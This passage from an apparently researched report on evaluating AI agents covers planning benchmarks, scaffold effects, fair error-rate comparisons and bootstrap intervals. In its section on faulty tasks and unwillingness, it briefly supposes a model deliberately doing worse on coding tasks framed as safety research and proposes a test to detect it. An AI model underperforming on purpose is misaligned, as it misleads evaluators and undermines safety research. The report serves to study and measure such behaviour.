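| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | 38.8% |

All 12 models did better at choosing the next actions than at writing a whole plan, as expected, since a whole plan offers more chances to go wrong. The gap varied by model. GPT-4o chose the next actions correctly more than half the time but seldom wrote a sound plan, whereas GPT-5 did almost equally well at both. These tests don't show how the models would do if they played a task from the beginning, because each case starts from a record someone else prepared, which doesn't include the model's own earlier errors.

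The types of error also differed between writing a whole plan and choosing the next actions. GPT-5's whole plans most often broke a stated constraint (16.4% of cases), and faulty logic was less common (6.3%). When it chose the next actions, faulty logic was more common (16.3%) than broken constraints (5.9%). The model is probably more likely to overlook a constraint from the original request when it has to write a long plan in one go.

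Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones also lowered GPT-5's accuracy more on whole plans than on next actions, by 22 percentage points compared with about 7.

An experiment in the benchmark separates planning from execution more directly. Three models wrote plans for tasks in two simulated environments. A critic pointed out the errors in each plan, the model revised it, and the same software carried out both versions. On customer-service tasks, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward for completing the tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.69.

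Better plans therefore helped, though much less than one would expect from the judge's scores. If each task was scored either 0 or 1, then in at least 14.5% of the tasks the judge rated the plan correct and the agent still failed. Either the agent executed those plans badly or the judge had approved plans that didn't work.

When InternVL3.5-241B reviewed its own whole plans using a list of error types, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 51.3%. The same kind of review lowered its accuracy on next actions from 79.3% to 72.0%, apparently because it sometimes changed a correct choice to a wrong one.

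### Faulty tasks, scaffolds and unwillingness

A pattern of errors may come from a faulty task and have nothing to do with how well the model plans or carries out its plans. The impossible river crossings are an extreme case. A less obvious one is the block-stacking prompt that Shojaee and colleagues used, which asked for the fewest possible moves although the checker accepted any solution. Lawsen points out that models that tried to follow this instruction were attempting a much harder problem than the one the researchers scored.

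Models often don't object to an impossible task. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* contains 400 such tasks, which a model should refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of those with contradictory requirements but 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of those that lacked a necessary tool. An evaluator who didn't know that a task was impossible would see a confident plan that failed and might well blame the model's planning. For a puzzle, the evaluator can avoid this mistake by first running a solver to check that a solution exists.

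The scaffold can also change the type of error. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, agents that had to describe each action in full often produced actions that didn't exist. Invalid actions were much rarer when agents chose from a numbered list, but unsure agents then tended to pick an arbitrary number. The errors therefore look like ignorance of the rules in the first format and like bad planning in the second.

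Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar change in the Tower of Hanoi. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns proposing moves, they began to struggle with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without finishing. A single copy did much better on the same puzzles, so the loops can't be due only to a limit on the model's ability to plan.

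A model may also be able to do a task and not do it. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became hardest, even with plenty of room left, which could be a sign of giving up. Monti and colleagues, however, found that reasoning kept getting longer as the corridor did. The amount of reasoning is weak evidence of unwillingness, since a model that makes an early error may also finish sooner. A better test keeps the work the same and changes only its stated purpose. If a model did consistently worse on a set of coding tasks when the prompt presented them as safety research than when it presented them as capabilities research, a lack of ability would not explain the gap.

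## Comparing error counts between models fairly

A model that stops after ten steps has few chances to make an error. A stronger model may reach the harder parts of a task and make more errors there. Raw counts therefore partly measure how long a model keeps going, and a fair comparison has to separate that from how well it chooses its actions.

### Two models on 100 tasks

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A averages 10 steps and 1 error per task and solves 30 tasks. Model B averages 60 steps and 3 errors per task and solves 70.

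| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per episode | 1 | 3 | A |
| Errors per solved task | 3.3 | 4.3 | A |
| Errors per 100 steps | 10 | 5 | B |
| Tasks solved | 30 | 70 | B |

All four rows use the same totals of 100 errors in 1,000 steps for A and 300 errors in 6,000 steps for B. Errors per episode matter most to someone who has to clean up after each run. Errors per 100 steps come closer to measuring judgement, but a model can lower that rate by adding harmless steps, such as rereading files. Errors per solved task include the errors made in failed runs, so this measure favours a model that quits hard tasks early.

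The choice between A and B depends on how much harm an error does relative to the value of a solved task. If a solved task has value v and an error does harm c, A's net value is 30v − 100c and B's is 70v − 300c. B is better when a solved task's value exceeds the harm from five errors. That is likely if the errors are mistyped commands, but less likely if they are deleted files.

An evaluator can also compare the models over the same steps, for example by counting errors only in the first ten. Some of A's runs will end before step ten, so the evaluator should divide the errors at each step by the number of runs still going.

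### When the better model reaches harder states

Even the error rate per step can rank two models in the wrong order. In the next hypothetical example, model D makes half as many errors per step as model C in both the easy and the hard parts of the tasks.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy parts | 36 errors in 900 steps (4%) | 40 errors in 2,000 steps (2%) |
| Hard parts | 20 errors in 100 steps (20%) | 400 errors in 4,000 steps (10%) |
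| Overall | 56 errors in 1,000 steps (5.6%) | 440 errors in 6,000 steps (7.3%) |

D has the higher overall rate because it spends most of its steps in the hard parts, which C seldom reaches. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a similar reversal in real runs. They compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 software repairs. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which helps explain why its failed runs were longer. The second comparison also has a weakness, because the agents that solve a task may be the ones that work longer on everything. A raw error count that grows with the length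 of the run will therefore be affected by both task difficulty and how long each agent tends to work.

Error counts are easier to interpret when other conditions match. On one of these tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36 in the same scaffold. Claude made no syntax errors and solved the task, while GPT-4 made 28 and failed.

### Using the same tasks

The simplest remedy is to compare models only on tasks that all of them attempted. Duan and colleagues went further when they compared how often three models repaired their errors on desktop tasks. They calculated each model's repair rate for all tasks and again for only the tasks on which all three models had made errors. The first and last columns below come from their totals for all tasks.

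| Model | Errors per run | Repaired, all tasks | Repaired, shared tasks | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 43.8% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 64.4% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 52.7% | 0.31 |

The order of the models stays the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Kimi grows from 5.0 to 11.7 percentage points. Kimi evidently made many of its repairs on tasks where at least one other model made no errors, and those tasks were probably easier.

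The shared tasks exclude every task that at least one model completed without errors, so they can be used to compare repair rates but not how often models make errors. Although Kimi had a lower repair rate, it made the fewest errors per run and left the fewest unrepaired.

Missing runs can also bias a comparison. Duan and colleagues discarded 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 360 runs because of incomplete or inconsistent annotations, but only 21 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 360 and 13 of Kimi's 356. If runs with many errors were harder to annotate, discarding them made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better than it was.

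Zhao and colleagues had each of seven models attempt the same 89 terminal tasks in each of three scaffolds. They started with 240 tasks and dropped those without a run for all 21 model-scaffold pairs. Of the remaining 1,869 runs, 75 were still missing because of failed executions. The filter makes the comparison fairer but may favour short tasks, since a long task is more likely to time out for at least one of the 21 pairs. Differences between models that appear mainly on long tasks would then look smaller than they are.

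### Using the same scaffold

The pass rates in this grid range from 19% to 45%. Neither the grid nor the tests by Duan and colleagues include any of the newest models.

| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29% | 31% | 29% |
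| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% |

Changing only the scaffold raised Gemini's pass rate from 19% to 40%. DeepSeek ranked sixth of the seven models with the MiniSWE scaffold and first with Terminus2. Each pass rate comes from at most 89 runs, so a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Most of the rankings of models on the same scaffold could therefore be due to chance, but Gemini's 21-point gain is less likely to be.

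On software repairs, Mehtiyev and Assunção found the model mattered more than the scaffold. The gap they report between scaffolds shrank from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. The trend is less smooth than it looks, because the last gap involves a different pair of scaffolds from the first two, and a third scaffold with Claude 4 Sonnet scored 10.2 points higher than the weakest one. Scaffolds may well matter less for stronger models, but an evaluator can't assume their effect is negligible.

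The scaffold also affects the denominator. A scaffold that accepts several commands per turn will record fewer steps for the same work, so the same number of errors gives a higher rate per 100 steps.

### Equal budgets and the same treatment of invalid output

Each model should get the same budget. In GridProbe, Zhang and colleagues allow three times as many moves as a reference solution needs, or 57 moves for a typical Sokoban level. In interactive play, a turn without a valid answer moves nothing but counts toward the turn limit. These rules are the same for all seven models, but the limits on response length differ. Among the open models, those that answer directly can write up to 1,024 tokens per response, while those that reason first can write up to 32,768 when solving levels.

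Models can therefore make the same number of moves while using very different amounts of computation. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) includes the number of generated tokens in one of its statistical models to test whether extra computation explains differences between its experimental conditions. Equal budgets still won't ensure equal exposure, because a model can stop before using its whole budget, as model A does.

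How a study scores unusable output can largely determine its result. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 saved states of failed terminal runs. In 487 of 864 episodes, the model didn't follow the required protocol, and the attempt scored zero. Only 364 episodes produced a result from the test program. The success rates, between 1.4% and 8.3% in the main comparison, therefore depend as much on following the protocol as on repairing errors.

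Leaving out the unusable episodes would create a different bias, because a model might follow the protocol mainly on easy cases. It is better to report the share of usable episodes, the success rate among them, and the overall success rate.

### Starting from the same mid-run state

Two models that begin the same task soon reach different states, so their later errors are not directly comparable. The desktop tests by Bu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting every model from the same damaged states.

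Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a similar test, in which five stronger models took over terminal runs that GPT-4o-mini had failed. The stronger models solved 11.2% of these tasks on average, compared with 26.3% of the original benchmark from a fresh start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a fresh start (34.8%) but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a fresh start and came first in recovery.

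*Recovery-Bench*, the paper on this test, concludes that recovery is a distinct ability. The change in ranking fits that conclusion, but GPT-5 may have scored low from a fresh start because Letta's scaffold suited it badly in that setting. On the 89 tasks that Zhao and colleagues selected from the same benchmark, GPT-5 solved 34–45%, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4. The fall in the average is also hard to interpret, because the recovery test leaves out every task that GPT-4o-mini could solve.

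The starting state includes what the model knows about the earlier attempt. The models Letta tested did worse when they started from the damaged environment alone than from a fresh one, worse again with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. A fair comparison must therefore give every model the same history and the same files. Bu and colleagues convert the recorded steps into each agent's usual format so that unfamiliar notation doesn't disadvantage some agents. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares two ways of recovering. It starts both from identical copies of the failed state, resets their failure counters and stops them under the same rule.

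The saved state also has to be reproducible. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) replays each recorded action sequence several times and keeps only those that succeed every time. It takes the sequences from each model's own successful runs and then pushes the model off course. This tests each model in situations it actually reaches, but a stronger model will contribute states from harder tasks, so shared states are better for ranking models.

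A ranking alone can hide the fact that every option usually fails. Suppose one repair strategy works 90% of the time and another 80%. If each gets one trial, only the first succeeds in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), only the second succeeds in 8% (0.1 × 0.8), and the rest are ties. Strategies that work 20% and 10% of the time give the same figures (0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.1).

Xu and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds for any number of trials, so a record of winners can't show whether recovery usually works. For one of their models, repeated tests identified the same best strategy 85.4% of the time, although the chosen strategies succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Whenever the results matched, all the strategies had failed and therefore tied.

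### Intervals that resample whole tasks

Because errors come in streaks, an interval that treats every step as separate evidence will be too narrow.

Model B made 5 errors per 100 steps over 6,000 steps. If its steps were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.4 to 5.6. But if the steps came from 100 runs of 60 steps each, and all the errors fell in 30 of those runs, ten in each, the interval would be about 3.5 to 6.5, nearly three times as wide.

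The usual solution is a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, does it as follows:

1. For each task, average the results of its repeated runs.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the original set.
3. Average the results of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

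For errors per 100 steps, the evaluator would instead keep each drawn task's errors and steps together, then divide total errors by total steps in each sample.

Repeated runs of one task also resemble each other. In a pilot for *ClawsBench*, their correlation was 0.48. With five runs per task, a standard formula gives a variance 2.92 times (1 + 4 × 0.48) that for independent runs, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, which also used five runs per task, found that intervals based on single attempts were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

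When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the difference between them on each task and resample those differences. This removes the variation from some tasks being hard for both models. With the 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, a paired comparison can reliably detect a gap of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models, while the smallest gap an unpaired comparison can reliably detect is 18.3 points. Halving the detectable gap normally takes four times as many tasks, so pairing helped about as much as quadrupling the benchmark.

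*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports three kinds of uncertainty separately: how much a score might change with other tasks, how sure one can be that one model beats another on the same tasks, and how much a model's results vary between runs of the same task. Measuring variation between runs requires more than one run per task, and the grid of Zhao and colleagues has only one.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* also uses stricter significance tests when it compares many models. The grid's 21 pairs of model and scaffold allow 210 comparisons, and about ten would appear significant at the 5% level by chance even if all the pairs were equally good.

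### What a report should state

Other researchers can reproduce a set of error counts only if the report states:

- the exact versions and settings of the models and scaffolds
- the tasks, the number of runs of each, and the runs left out for each model, with reasons
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and what counts as one step
- what happens after an invalid action or an unreadable answer, and how it affects the score
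- what counts as an error or a repair, whether repeated attempts count once, and who or what assigned the labels
- for mid-run tests, where the starting states came from and what history the model saw
- the total runs, steps, errors, repairs and solved tasks behind every rate
- how the intervals were calculated, including whether they resample whole tasks and pair the models
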